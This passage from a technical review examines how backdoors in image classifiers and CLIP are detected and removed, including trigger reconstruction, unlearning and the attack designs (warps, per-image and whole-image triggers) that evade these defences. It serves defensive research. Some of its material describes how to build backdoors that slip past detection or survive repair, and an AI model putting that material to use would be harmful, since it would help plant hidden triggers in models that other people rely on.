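The first bracket is the change in the weights from unlearning, and the second is the change from learning the backdoor. If unlearning exactly reverses the backdoor step, the sum is zero and the condition holds. The unlearning step must also not change the outputs for clean images. Zhu and colleagues summarise the two requirements by saying that the unlearning task should be parallel and opposed to the backdoor task, and orthogonal to the clean task.

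They call this a necessary condition, but their proof shows only that exact reversal is sufficient. The equation requires the combined weight change to have no effect on triggered images, and many weight changes other than exact reversal satisfy it. In the two-channel example, the backdoor moved the contributions from (0, 0) to (6, 6). Moving them to either (0, 0) or (−6, 6) removes the planted trigger's gain.

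A defender may not need complete unlearning either. The planted trigger fails as soon as its gain drops below the amount needed to flip an image, and this can happen even with imperfect alignment. The theory gives a direction to aim for, but no limit on how far off a repair can be and still work.

The derivation also depends on two assumptions about the attack. The first is that the model learns the clean images and the backdoor in separate steps, although a poisoned model actually learns them together. To justify this, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: both tasks together, the backdoor mostly first, and the clean task mostly first. All three ended with similar clean accuracy and ASR. This supports the assumption, but BadNets was the only attack they tried, and each stage included a few examples from the other task.

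The second assumption is that the backdoor and clean tasks are orthogonal, so that learning one doesn't disturb the other. This is plausible when the trigger is a white square, which has nothing to do with the shapes of digits. It is much less plausible for clean-label attacks, where the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, without changing their labels. The model then learns the trigger together with the class's real features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks overlap in such cases, so a repair can't be fully aligned with one and orthogonal to the other.

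They derive a test for individual training images from the alignment condition. An image is useful for unlearning if the backdoored model puts it in the target class but the clean model would still classify it correctly. This rules out patterns that work by imitating the target class, since the clean model would misclassify those too. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that unlearning will stop the planted trigger from working. In the first two-channel case, the reconstructed trigger passes because the clean model has neither channel, yet unlearning it still leaves b.

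*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) instead bases its theory on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. It derives an upper bound on the risk from the backdoor that depends mainly on adversarial examples that fool both the backdoored model and the repaired one. A planted trigger that survives the repair fools both models, so training the model to resist every change that fools both should remove the trigger's effect too. The defender doesn't have to know which of these examples resembles the planted trigger, but the search for them must be wide enough to include changes like it, and a large or unusual trigger may lie outside that range.

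### Repairs that aim for alignment

Zhu and colleagues turned their condition into a repair method called BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning). It computes a separate adversarial change for each image instead of reconstructing one trigger for all images. It then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly, and repeats the process as the model changes.

The defender has neither θ_c nor any images with the planted trigger, so the method has to estimate the backdoor's direction. When computing an altered image x̃, it rewards a large value of

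⟨z(x̃) − z(x), w_b − w⟩

where z is the feature vector, w_b holds the last-layer weights of the backdoored model and w holds those of the model under repair. In the theory, the second term would be the difference between the backdoored and clean models. Here it is only the difference that the repair has made so far, which starts at zero. If the early steps go in a poor direction, nothing in this term corrects them.

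Other terms keep the altered image recognisable as its original class and limit changes to weights that matter for clean images, much as BAERASER's penalty does. One version of the method requires the target class, and another works without it.

The table compares the planted trigger's ASR after repair by the second version and by Neural Cleanse. Blended fades another picture into the image, Refool adds a reflection, and SIG and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. Before repair, ASR was above 93% except for SIG on GTSRB, where it was 66%. The defender had 5% of the clean training data.

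| Attack | CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10, BI-BAU | Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse | Tiny-ImageNet, BI-BAU | GTSRB, Neural Cleanse | GTSRB, BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Refool | 18.3% | 4.1% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 64.3% | 6.8% |
| SIG | 99.6% | 0.5% | 93.8% | 8.5% | 52.1% | 17.9% |
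| Narcissus | 80.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 11.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Neural Cleanse mostly did well against BadNets and Blended and badly against the attacks that mix the trigger with ordinary features, as the theory suggests. The two clear exceptions were Narcissus on Tiny-ImageNet, which it removed completely, and BadNets on GTSRB, which it left at 93.6%. Wang and colleagues had reduced BadNets on GTSRB to 0.14% with the same method but a different network. These figures don't show whether Neural Cleanse flagged the right class, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with carry-over.

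Fine-tuning on the right images can remove these backdoors. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images containing the planted trigger, which left an ASR of 0% for SIG, 0.5% for Narcissus and 2.6% for Refool. Neural Cleanse left SIG at 99.6%, so the problem must have been in what its search found or failed to flag.

BI-BAU's results look much better, but Zhu and colleagues chose its settings separately for different attacks. The parameter that balances alignment with the backdoor against preserving clean features was 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG and Narcissus. They also changed the learning rate and the weight of one penalty. A defender who doesn't know which attack they face can't tune the settings this way, so they should expect worse results.

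Supplying the target class didn't always help, either. With it, BI-BAU left the Blended backdoor on GTSRB at 67.8%, while the version without it removed the backdoor completely. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

It is also unclear whether reconstructing a trigger is the weaker strategy. BTI-DBF, a newer reconstruction method, tries to separate out the features that a model uses for ordinary images before it searches for a trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet it left an average ASR of 1.4% over eight attacks, including three whose triggers warp the image or vary with it. BI-BAU's eight results average 4.4% (the paper's printed average of 1.9% doesn't match its own rows), and clean accuracy was about 41% for both. On CIFAR-10 BI-BAU did better, with an average of 1.4% compared with 16.8% for BTI-DBF. Most of that gap comes from the SIG attack, which BTI-DBF left at 83.3%.

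Zhu and colleagues also tested whether alignment itself makes the difference by adding their alignment terms to ordinary adversarial training. Plain adversarial training already accounted for most of the drop in the planted trigger's ASR. Adding the terms lowered ASR further against BadNets, from 17.3% to 2.1%, but raised it slightly against the other three attacks, for example from 0.3% to 1.5% for Refool. Average clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1% to 80.8%. The terms mattered more in tests that tried to reactivate the backdoor after repair.

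The other half of the condition, that unlearning should be orthogonal to the clean task, has better support. Zhu and colleagues built two attacks designed to make the features of triggered images resemble those of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% and 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 17 points, from about 92% to 75%. On the eight standard attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points.

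## What if the trigger varies with each image or warps it?

The repairs described so far mostly had to find a patch or faint overlay that looks the same in every image. Several attacks instead use a different pattern in each image or warp the image slightly. Neural Cleanse usually fails to detect these backdoors. It is less clear whether they would survive unlearning if a defender did detect them, because few experiments test unlearning separately from detection.

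### Three triggers that no stamp can copy

*Input Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second neural network to draw a trigger pattern for each image, and rewards it for drawing different patterns for different images. The classifier also learns to ignore a pattern drawn for another image, so a defender who recovers one image's trigger can't reuse it on others.

ISSBA, an attack that Li and colleagues published in 2021, hides its trigger as faint noise. An encoder network encodes a short text string, associated with the target class, as noise added to the image. The string stays the same, but the noise depends on the image.

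*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image without adding anything to it. A smooth, fixed map determines where in the original image each pixel's colour comes from, usually a very short distance away, and the result looks like the same photograph. Nguyen and Tran explained the trick to 40 people and asked them to tell genuine pictures of traffic signs from warped ones. The participants got 28% of the answers wrong, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

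Neural Cleanse can't return any of these triggers, even with a larger mask or no size penalty. Its formula computes each pixel's new value from only that pixel's old value and two fixed numbers, one from the mask and one from the pattern. Suppose two photographs have the same grey at some position, but the pixel to its left is black in the first and white in the second. A warp that shifts this part of the picture one pixel to the right makes the position black in the first photograph and white in the second, but the formula has to give it the same new value in both. The formula can't reproduce Input-Aware or ISSBA triggers for the same reason, since their networks compute the change at each pixel from the whole image.

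This rules out finding the planted trigger, but some fixed stamp might still activate the backdoor, as one did in the first version of WaNet. Nguyen and Tran began by training models on warped images with the target label, as in *BadNets*. The models learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the bending itself. Neural Cleanse then found a small pattern of scattered points for the target class and flagged the model.

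To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added correctly labelled images with other, random warps. The artefacts no longer predicted the target class, so the model had to learn the particular warp. Neural Cleanse's pattern for "airplane" now looked like an airplane, as it does on a clean model. The anomaly index stayed below 2 on all four datasets, and on two of them it was lower than for the clean model.

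In that extra step, the attacker unlearns other warps before a defender can, while keeping the planted one. Input-Aware similarly trains the classifier to ignore other images' patterns. Both attacks therefore remove many of the alternative triggers that a search could have found in an ordinary BadNets model.

### Missing the backdoor and failing to remove it

A defender who relies on Neural Cleanse therefore leaves WaNet's trigger working at its full attack success rate, 99.55% on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and Tran used Neural Cleanse only as a detector, so we can't infer from their result what unlearning would do to a warping trigger.

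Detection was also poor in later tests. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained ten CIFAR-10 models per attack, each with a different target class, and ran each search five times per model. Neural Cleanse's trigger was for the right class in all 50 runs on BadNets, but in only eight on WaNet and nine on Input-Aware, compared with about five expected from guessing.

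Other searches for fixed patterns have the same trouble. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues ran four of them on 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, for a total of 80 tests per attack. The searches flagged the model in 78 tests for BadNets, 34 for WaNet and 12 for Input-Aware. TABOR flagged three of the 20 models for WaNet, three of 20 for Input-Aware and three of 20 clean models, so its flags did not distinguish models with either attack from clean ones.

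Given all this, the full repair worked surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, including the unlearning, on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with each of the three attacks. The planted trigger's ASR fell from 99.9% to 11.4% for WaNet, from 99.9% to 2.7% for Input-Aware, and from 99.1% to 10.3% for ISSBA. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

The most likely explanation is that most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning itself, whatever trigger the search had found. A repair called NAD fine-tunes the model on clean images, guided by a second, already repaired copy, without searching for a trigger. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, with the same share of clean data (5%), NAD brought WaNet down to 6.9% and Input-Aware to 17.5%. These results don't prove the explanation, because NAD is a stronger treatment than plain fine-tuning. A control that fine-tuned on clean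 images only, like the one in the original Neural Cleanse experiments, would have helped to settle the question, but the comparison by Zhu and colleagues didn't include one.

Their models may also have differed from the original attack. Their WaNet model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 94.2% for Nguyen and Tran's, which suggests that it was trained differently. If the training left artefacts that a stamp could exploit, as in the first version of WaNet, such a stamp would have been easier for Neural Cleanse to find.

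The repair also appears to have been shallow. Zhu and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the backdoor-related activity inside each repaired model resembled that of the backdoored one. For WaNet, the score was 0.67 after Neural Cleanse and 0.22 after BTI-DBF, the newer method from Xu and colleagues, even though ASR was nearly the same after both repairs.

Missed detection is well documented for these attacks, but the evidence that a backdoor survives unlearning is weaker. A proper test of whether it survives needs a search that first finds the right target class. Unlearning may still be incomplete after such a search, since Abad, Franch and colleagues found that it is incomplete for Input-Aware triggers even when the defender knows the real ones.

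### FeatureRE: a fixed pattern inside the network

Wang, Mei and colleagues' method, FeatureRE, still uses a mask and a fixed pattern but applies them to the network's features instead of the image's pixels. It splits the network in two after the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into features a, and the second part, B, turns the features into a class.

FeatureRE is based on an observation about six attacks, including WaNet and Input-Aware. On most triggered images, the neurons most involved in the backdoor took similar values, whatever else the image showed. A trigger's pixels can therefore vary from image to image while its features stay nearly constant. Fixing the values of some features and leaving the rest free defines a flat region of feature space, which the paper calls a hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for this region.

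It overwrites part of the feature vector,

a′ = (1 − m)·a + m·t

and minimises ℓ(y_t, B(a′)), the loss for the suspected class. This is the Neural Cleanse formula with features in place of pixels. The mask m selects features, and t holds the values they should take.

A pixel has a natural range, but a feature doesn't, so the search could easily settle on values that no image would ever produce. To prevent this, FeatureRE also trains a network F that transforms images, and takes t to be the average of the selected features over the transformed images. There are three constraints:

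- F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared error of at most 0.15 on normalised images.
- The selected features must have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 across the transformed images, which keeps them nearly constant.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

The method still has to check each possible target class, and it flags a class if overwriting the features makes the model assign more than 80% of images to that class. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 18 of 20 WaNet models and 19 of 20 Input-Aware models, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it flagged four of five ISSBA models and none of five clean ones.

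FeatureRE flips the sign of the selected features for every image that passes through the network, rather than changing the weights to unlearn what it finds. With ten clean images per class, this reduced the planted trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 0.04% for WaNet and from 92.4% to 0.38% for Input-Aware, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. These results show that the search found neurons the backdoor needs, but not that fine-tuning on the transformed images would have worked. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested only detection on ISSBA.

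The effect of mask size fits the earlier evidence that backdoors have spare capacity. When the mask covered 1% of the features, flipping them left the WaNet trigger with an attack success rate of 57.8%. A 2% mask lowered that to 0.5%. A 7% mask stopped the trigger from working entirely, but clean accuracy fell to 90.1%, about two points below the model's original level.

Xu and colleagues later retested FeatureRE and got almost the same figures for these two attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.02% and 0.39%. But it did much worse against the simpler trigger of BadNets, where the ASR after repair was 35.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 100% on GTSRB. It also failed completely on CIFAR-10 against BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. Its success against Input-Aware did not fully carry over to larger images, and the ASR after repair was 27.5% on ImageNet.

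In the retest, FeatureRE's transformed images pointed to the right class in only nine of 50 runs on WaNet and 11 of 50 on Input-Aware, yet the repair removed both backdoors. This may be because the loss depends on the spliced features a′ and doesn't require the model to put the transformed image F(x) itself in the target class. The mask can therefore be right even if F is a poor copy of the trigger, and the repair uses only the mask. If this is the reason, a defender who fine-tuned on FeatureRE's images would probably get a much worse result than one who flipped the neurons.

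An attacker can also work against FeatureRE's main assumption, that backdoor features can be separated from ordinary ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models with an added penalty that mixes the two, and FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The penalty also lowered the models' accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, so a user who knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious.

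### UNICORN: a fixed pattern in another representation

A quantity that doubles each year isn't growing by a fixed amount, but its logarithm is. *UNICORN* applies the same idea to triggers. A change that differs from image to image in pixels may become a single fixed pattern once a suitable transformation has put the image in another form. The search therefore looks for the transformation together with the mask and pattern:

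x′ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·Δ)

The network P converts the image, the method applies the mask and pattern as usual, and the network Q converts the result back. If P and Q leave their inputs unchanged, the method is the same as Neural Cleanse.

Two networks with this much freedom could turn any photograph into an airplane, so the method relies heavily on constraints. Converting an image and then converting it back without adding a trigger must return nearly the same image. The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image, and the triggered image must look similar to the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity.

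Under the remaining constraint, *UNICORN* combines a small set of features from a triggered image with the rest of the features from a different, clean image, and requires the model to still choose the target class. A real backdoor should pass this test because it overrides whatever else the image shows. On WaNet with one network design, the reconstructed trigger's ASR was 85.9% with this constraint and 58.8% without it. But the constraint isn't enough by itself. Adding it to Neural Cleanse against a photo-filter trigger raised the reconstructed trigger's ASR only from 63.6% to 70.4%, because the search could still only produce stamps.

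On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with WaNet, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger had an attack success rate of 99.95% on new images, compared with 61.9% for Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN flagged 18 of 20 WaNet models and Neural Cleanse flagged eight, but UNICORN took 2.7 times as long.

These figures all describe the reconstructed trigger. *UNICORN* doesn't report the planted trigger's ASR after unlearning, so there is no direct evidence of how well the method repairs a model. Its experiments also don't include Input-Aware or ISSBA. When Xu and colleagues ran the method on Input-Aware, it identified the right class in nine of 50 runs, no better than Neural Cleanse. On WaNet, it did so in 43 of 50. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, so it makes sense that a learned transformation can capture it. Input-Aware generates a new pattern for each image, and there may be no convenient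 representation in which all those patterns are the same.

### BTI-DBF: setting ordinary features aside first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both try to describe the backdoor, though the defender knows nothing about it. BTI-DBF, by Xu and colleagues, starts from the defender's clean images instead. It first identifies the features the model needs for those images, then looks for a trigger among the remaining features.

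As before, A turns the image into features and B classifies them. The first step looks for a mask m that minimises

ℓ(y, B(m·A(x))) − ℓ(y, B((1 − m)·A(x)))

over the clean images, where y is the correct label. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the image correctly, and the features that it discards should lead to wrong answers. The discarded group is where the backdoor should be.

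The second step trains a network G that takes an image and returns a triggered version of it. Training minimises

‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

while keeping G(x) within a set distance of x. This leaves the ordinary features as they were and changes the others as much as possible. Since G computes its output from the image, its trigger can be different every time, as Input-Aware and ISSBA require.

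Neither formula includes a target class, so a single search replaces the usual separate search for each class. On CIFAR-10 it took about a minute, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time, and the time saved grows with the number of classes. The triggered images indicated the correct target class in all 50 runs on both WaNet and Input-Aware. When Xu and colleagues skipped the first step and searched over all the features together, the images indicated the correct class in 12 runs on WaNet and 11 on Input-Aware.

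The repair is unlearning in the ordinary sense, with an extra term. It minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + ℓ(y, f(G(x))) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖

The first two terms train the model f to give the correct label with and without the trigger. The last term moves the triggered image's features toward those of the clean image, so training can't succeed by changing only the last layer. After each round of unlearning, the defender retrains G on the partly repaired model, then unlearns again.

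After a single round of search and unlearning, the planted trigger still had an ASR of 10.5% for WaNet and 6.8% for Input-Aware, even though the search reliably finds the right class for both. This is the clearest case for these attacks of unlearning falling short after a successful search. Repeating both steps lowered the ASR to 0.9% for WaNet and 1.2% for Input-Aware.

The gap was wider for some other triggers. One round left BppAttack at 42.3% and Blended at 31.8%, and repeating it reduced these to 5.0% and 7.9%. Xu and colleagues also got low figures for WaNet and Input-Aware on two other datasets: 0% for both on GTSRB, and 3.4% and 5.5% respectively on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points for WaNet and 2.2 for Input-Aware.

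The table shows the planted trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 after repair. Before repair, it was at least 92% in every case. A dash means the comparison has no repair result for that attack. The BI-BAU figures are for the version that doesn't need the target class.

| Repair | Tested by | WaNet | Input-Aware | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Zhu and colleagues | 11.4% | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| FeatureRE (flips neurons) | Wang, Mei and colleagues | 0.04% | 0.4% | – |
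| FeatureRE (flips neurons) | Xu and colleagues | 0.02% | 0.4% | – |
| BTI-DBF, one round | Xu and colleagues | 10.5% | 6.8% | – |
| BTI-DBF, repeated | Xu and colleagues | 0.9% | 1.2% | – |
| BTI-DBF | Zhu and colleagues | 8.9% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| BI-BAU | Zhu and colleagues | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

### Where the newer searches fail

BTI-DBF is now the reconstruction method that researchers usually compare new attacks and defences with, so most of what they have learned since 2024 about the limits of reconstruction comes from tests of it.

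The first step has a weakness. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of the mask m, and that the simplest way to lower the loss is to let m grow until nearly every entry is 1. The method then treats every feature as ordinary. With m equal to 1 everywhere, the second formula reduces to ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖, which is smallest when G returns the image unchanged, so the search finds no trigger.

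The first step is especially likely to leave backdoor features in the ordinary group by mistake. It uses only clean images, where the backdoor's neurons mostly have values near zero. Multiplying those values by the mask hardly affects the loss, so the search is unlikely to move the features out of that group. *BAN* replaces the first step with its own version and reports that this change overcomes the problem.

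BTI-DBF also has trouble with triggers that cover the whole image, even when the trigger is the same in every image. *REFINE* (2025) found that it recovered a BadNets patch well, but for Blended, which fades another picture into the image, it returned something very different from the planted trigger. That test was about removing triggers from incoming images, not unlearning. A poor match matters more for removal, because a filter built on the wrong trigger can damage the ordinary content and leave the real trigger in place.

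BTI-DBF fails more completely against the clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* (2026), which puts a dense pattern over the entire image. The backdoored model classified the images that BTI-DBF generated almost evenly across the classes, both on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset with 100 classes. A working trigger would have sent them to one class, so the search had found nothing that activates the backdoor. *Checkerboard* attributes this to the pattern overlapping with ordinary content everywhere, which leaves BTI-DBF nothing to separate. If that is right, mixing a trigger with ordinary features defeats this kind of search better than varying it from image to image.

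Zhu and colleagues found similar results in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF reduced the success rates of all three attacks in this section to below 10%. Success rates remained higher for Refool, which adds a reflection (20.6%), and Adap-Blend, which is designed to make backdoor features hard to tell from ordinary ones (30.4%). Xu and colleagues had reported 1.9% in their own test of Adap-Blend, so the results seem to depend on how researchers run BTI-DBF or the attack.

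Some of these figures should be read with caution. Zhu and colleagues report two sets of results for BTI-DBF on the same dataset and type of network. One set has 9.5% for ISSBA and 5.6% for Blended, while the other has 1.8% and 82.6%. They also attribute a failure on Narcissus to BTI-DBF in their text but to Neural Cleanse in their table. Differences of a few points between methods mean little here, and the Blended result is effectively unknown.

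A low ASR after repair can also be fragile. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the repaired models for a few epochs on data containing a small number of triggered images with the target label. This fine-tuning has little effect on a model that never had a backdoor. They did the same to models they had repaired by unlearning the real planted trigger, so the comparison shows what the defender loses by having only a reconstruction.

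| Attack | BTI-DBF: after repair | BTI-DBF: after further fine-tuning | Real trigger: after repair | Real trigger: after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 8.0% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Input-Aware | 3.8% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| ISSBA | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 26.1% |

For WaNet, the two repairs differ by less than eight points at first, but the one using BTI-DBF's reconstructed trigger doesn't last, while the other does. BTI-DBF's trigger was close enough to the warp to suppress its effect, but apparently not close enough to remove what the model had learned. Input-Aware shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. For ISSBA, the repair using the reconstructed trigger lasts better, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain why.

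Since 2025, the response has mostly been to stop reconstructing triggers. *REFINE* proposes a defence without reconstruction, on the grounds that a defender who has no triggered images can't count on a good reconstruction. BI-BAU doesn't have to write the trigger as one formula, so a trigger that varies with the image poses no special difficulty. After the further fine-tuning, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 12.8% for WaNet and 7.0% for each of the other two, which is far lower than BTI-DBF's on WaNet and slightly higher on ISSBA.

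But avoiding reconstruction doesn't guarantee a lasting repair. SAU, the method proposed in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, doesn't reconstruct the trigger either. In the same comparison, it cut WaNet's success rate to 1.8%, but further fine-tuning raised that to 96.1%, about as high as after BTI-DBF.

Zhu and colleagues also tried BI-BAU on a vision transformer, a larger and newer kind of network than the others in this section. It reduced the success rates of all three attacks to about 2% or less. After further fine-tuning, WaNet and ISSBA stayed below 5%, but Input-Aware rose to 10.4%, or to 47.7% with the version of BI-BAU that knows the target class.

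## What if the trigger is large or an ordinary feature of the scene?

Neural Cleanse's formula can describe a white square of any size exactly, which it can't do for a warp. A large square can still defeat the method because the size penalty makes the search drop any part of the square that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

Suppose the attacker plants a 16 × 16 square. If any 4 × 4 piece of it is enough to activate the backdoor, the target class stands out because its mask is small, but the defender unlearns only a fragment, and the rest of the square may still work. If the backdoor activates only when almost the whole square is present, a faithful reconstruction has a mask norm of nearly 256, which may be no smaller than the norms for other classes. The search may also find an unrelated pattern with fewer pixels, such as a crude drawing of the target class.

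### How large a patch can be

Wang and colleagues backdoored traffic-sign models using white squares as triggers, from 4 × 4 pixels (1.6% of the image) up to 16 × 16 (25%). The reconstructed triggers grew with the planted ones. Beyond 14 × 14, their norms were no longer distinguishable from those of the other 42 classes, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The paper doesn't report ASR after unlearning for these large squares. Since the reconstructions kept growing, they probably covered much of each square, and unlearning might have worked if the defender had known the target class.

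The largest detectable trigger covered 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the pattern needed to send nearly every image to a class nobody attacked. That pattern must make the class score higher than all the others, so it has to be larger with YouTube Face's 1,283 classes than with MNIST's ten. A larger planted trigger is therefore still small by comparison.

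The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though. A 14 × 14 square covers 19% of a traffic sign, so the limit there was almost the same as on MNIST, even though the traffic-sign model has 43 classes. How different the classes look presumably matters too.

### Faint patterns over the whole image

A trigger can cover the whole image and still be hard to see, whereas people would notice a white square covering a fifth of a road sign. Blended fades a picture into the image, and SIG adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computed a faint pattern that strengthens the target class's own features.

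The Narcissus pattern changes each colour value by at most 48 on a scale of 255, but the mask has to cover every pixel. For Neural Cleanse to make a change of 48, the mask needs a value of at least 0.19. Over a 32 × 32 image, the mask values add up to about 193, nearly the same as the 196 for a 14 × 14 square with a mask value of 1 at every pixel.

Zeng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model in which their trigger had an attack success rate of 97.1%. Neural Cleanse flagged no class, even when they added TABOR's check on the loss each search reached. They give two reasons. First, the search relies on the trigger being localised, so reconstruction becomes inaccurate when the trigger covers the image. Second, the patterns it finds for the other classes are spread over the whole image, so the target class doesn't stand out.

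In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the full repair removed Blended on CIFAR-10 but left Narcissus and SIG mostly working. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it removed Narcissus but not SIG, so the results only partly support the idea that more classes help.

The good result for Blended may have been partly luck. *TARE* (2026) repeated the attack with eight random seeds, and the Neural Cleanse repair met the paper's limit on remaining attack success for only three of them. Ordinary fine-tuning met that limit for none and left an average ASR of 87.5%. So the reconstructed trigger probably contributed to the three successes, but a defender couldn't have relied on it. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which compares many attacks and defences, also found Blended hard to remove. On four datasets, every defence scored low against it on a measure that combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean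 accuracy.

Repeating the search may not help. A repair called I-BAU alternates between finding a trigger and unlearning it, and in its original tests a single round removed most backdoors. When Zeng and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds on their model, the planted trigger still had some effect. Partway through, the search began returning patterns with recognisable features of the training classes. Unlearning these patterns lowered accuracy on clean inputs before it fully disabled the trigger.

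The Narcissus paper concludes that removing its trigger inevitably hurts accuracy, because the trigger's features are as persistent as those of the real classes. Zhu and colleagues' later results with BI-BAU suggest that the damage can be modest. BI-BAU nearly removed the Narcissus backdoor on CIFAR-10, and its repairs on that dataset lowered clean accuracy by only a few points on average.

### Whole-image triggers on CLIP

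Because CLIP matches images with whatever captions the user supplies, a defender can't search every possible target. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, start by looking for the target instead. They compute one disturbance that makes the model misclassify images in general, without choosing a class. They then pick the class whose share of the predictions rises most:

y_t = arg max (P_adv(y) − P_clean(y))

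P_clean(y) and P_adv(y) are the shares of clean and disturbed images that the model assigns to class y. In a model whose backdoor targeted "mushroom", P_adv was 97 percentage points higher than P_clean for that class. The second-largest increase was two points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

The next step is to search for a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does. The search pulls the altered image toward the target caption and penalizes moving too far from the original image's features, looking different from the original and using a large mask. The penalty weights are fixed during the search, so changing one shows its effect. The table gives the reconstructed trigger's ASR as the weight on mask size increases.

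| Planted trigger | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 81.70% | 83.73% | 48.75% | 43.32% |
| Blended | 93.97% | 90.21% | 20.02% | 10.02% |
| SIG stripes | 80.10% | 76.38% | 12.44% | 0.05% |

A heavy size penalty hurts the search for a patch but ruins it for the two whole-image triggers. The formula can describe a faded picture, so the penalty must be what stops the search from finding a working pattern. The penalty on looking different has a similar effect. Raising its weight from 1 to 10 cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR from 90% to 33% for Blended, but only from 84% to 65% for the patch. Neural Cleanse adjusts the size weight as it runs, so it would tend to return a large mask rather than a weak trigger.

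Sun, Li and colleagues chose a weight of 0.01. To repair the model, they fine-tune only the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger, so that those neurons respond the same way with and without it. Another loss term keeps the model's matches between clean images and captions close to what they were before the repair.

They also tried the repair with the first step's general disturbance instead of the reconstructed trigger. All figures below are the planted trigger's ASR on ImageNet photographs. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP.

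| Planted trigger | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned on the general disturbance | Tuned on the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 87.73% | 33.67% | 23.24% | 0.02% |
| Blended | 96.35% | 64.10% | 89.92% | 0.14% |
| SIG stripes | 82.57% | 55.59% | 58.91% | 0.28% |
| BadCLIP | 98.36% | 86.03% | 54.33% | 0.49% |

(The paper also gives 0.03% for SIG in the last column.) Clean accuracy fell by about five points for Blended and four for SIG.

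The last two columns are useful to compare because they use the same model and tuning method. The general disturbance can make the model assign nearly every image to the target class, as the mushroom example shows, yet tuning on it barely weakened Blended. This is evidence against the idea that any pattern works once the defender knows the class. Sun, Li and colleagues also found that, for BadCLIP, disturbed images and images with the planted trigger lay far apart in the model's feature space, even though both matched the target caption. The disturbance and the trigger therefore seem to produce the same classification in different ways.

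Tuning the model on the reconstructed trigger removed the SIG backdoor even though that trigger worked on only 76% of images.

However, InverTune's first step can pick the wrong target class. *GARD* (2026) tested it on BadCLIP with "banana" as the target. With the original patch trigger, InverTune correctly picked "banana", which received 76% of the predictions. When *GARD* replaced the patch with a computed pattern over the whole image, InverTune picked "screen", which received 73%, even though the new trigger worked with an ASR of 93.77%. A defender would then have reconstructed and removed a trigger for the wrong class.

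A trigger that covers the whole image isn't enough to cause this failure, because InverTune didn't fail on Blended and SIG, whose triggers also cover the whole image. *GARD* describes the first step as using a localised patch. A patch may activate some whole-image backdoors and miss others. If it misses, the most successful patch would lead to whatever class the model confuses most easily. A share of 73% looks convincing, so the defender gets no warning.

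### When the trigger is already in the picture

A semantic trigger is an object or attribute that belongs to the scene, so an attacker doesn't have to add anything to the image. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learned from mislabelled images with a rare natural feature. One model learned from images of green cars labelled "frog", and it classifies green cars as frogs but recognises other cars correctly.

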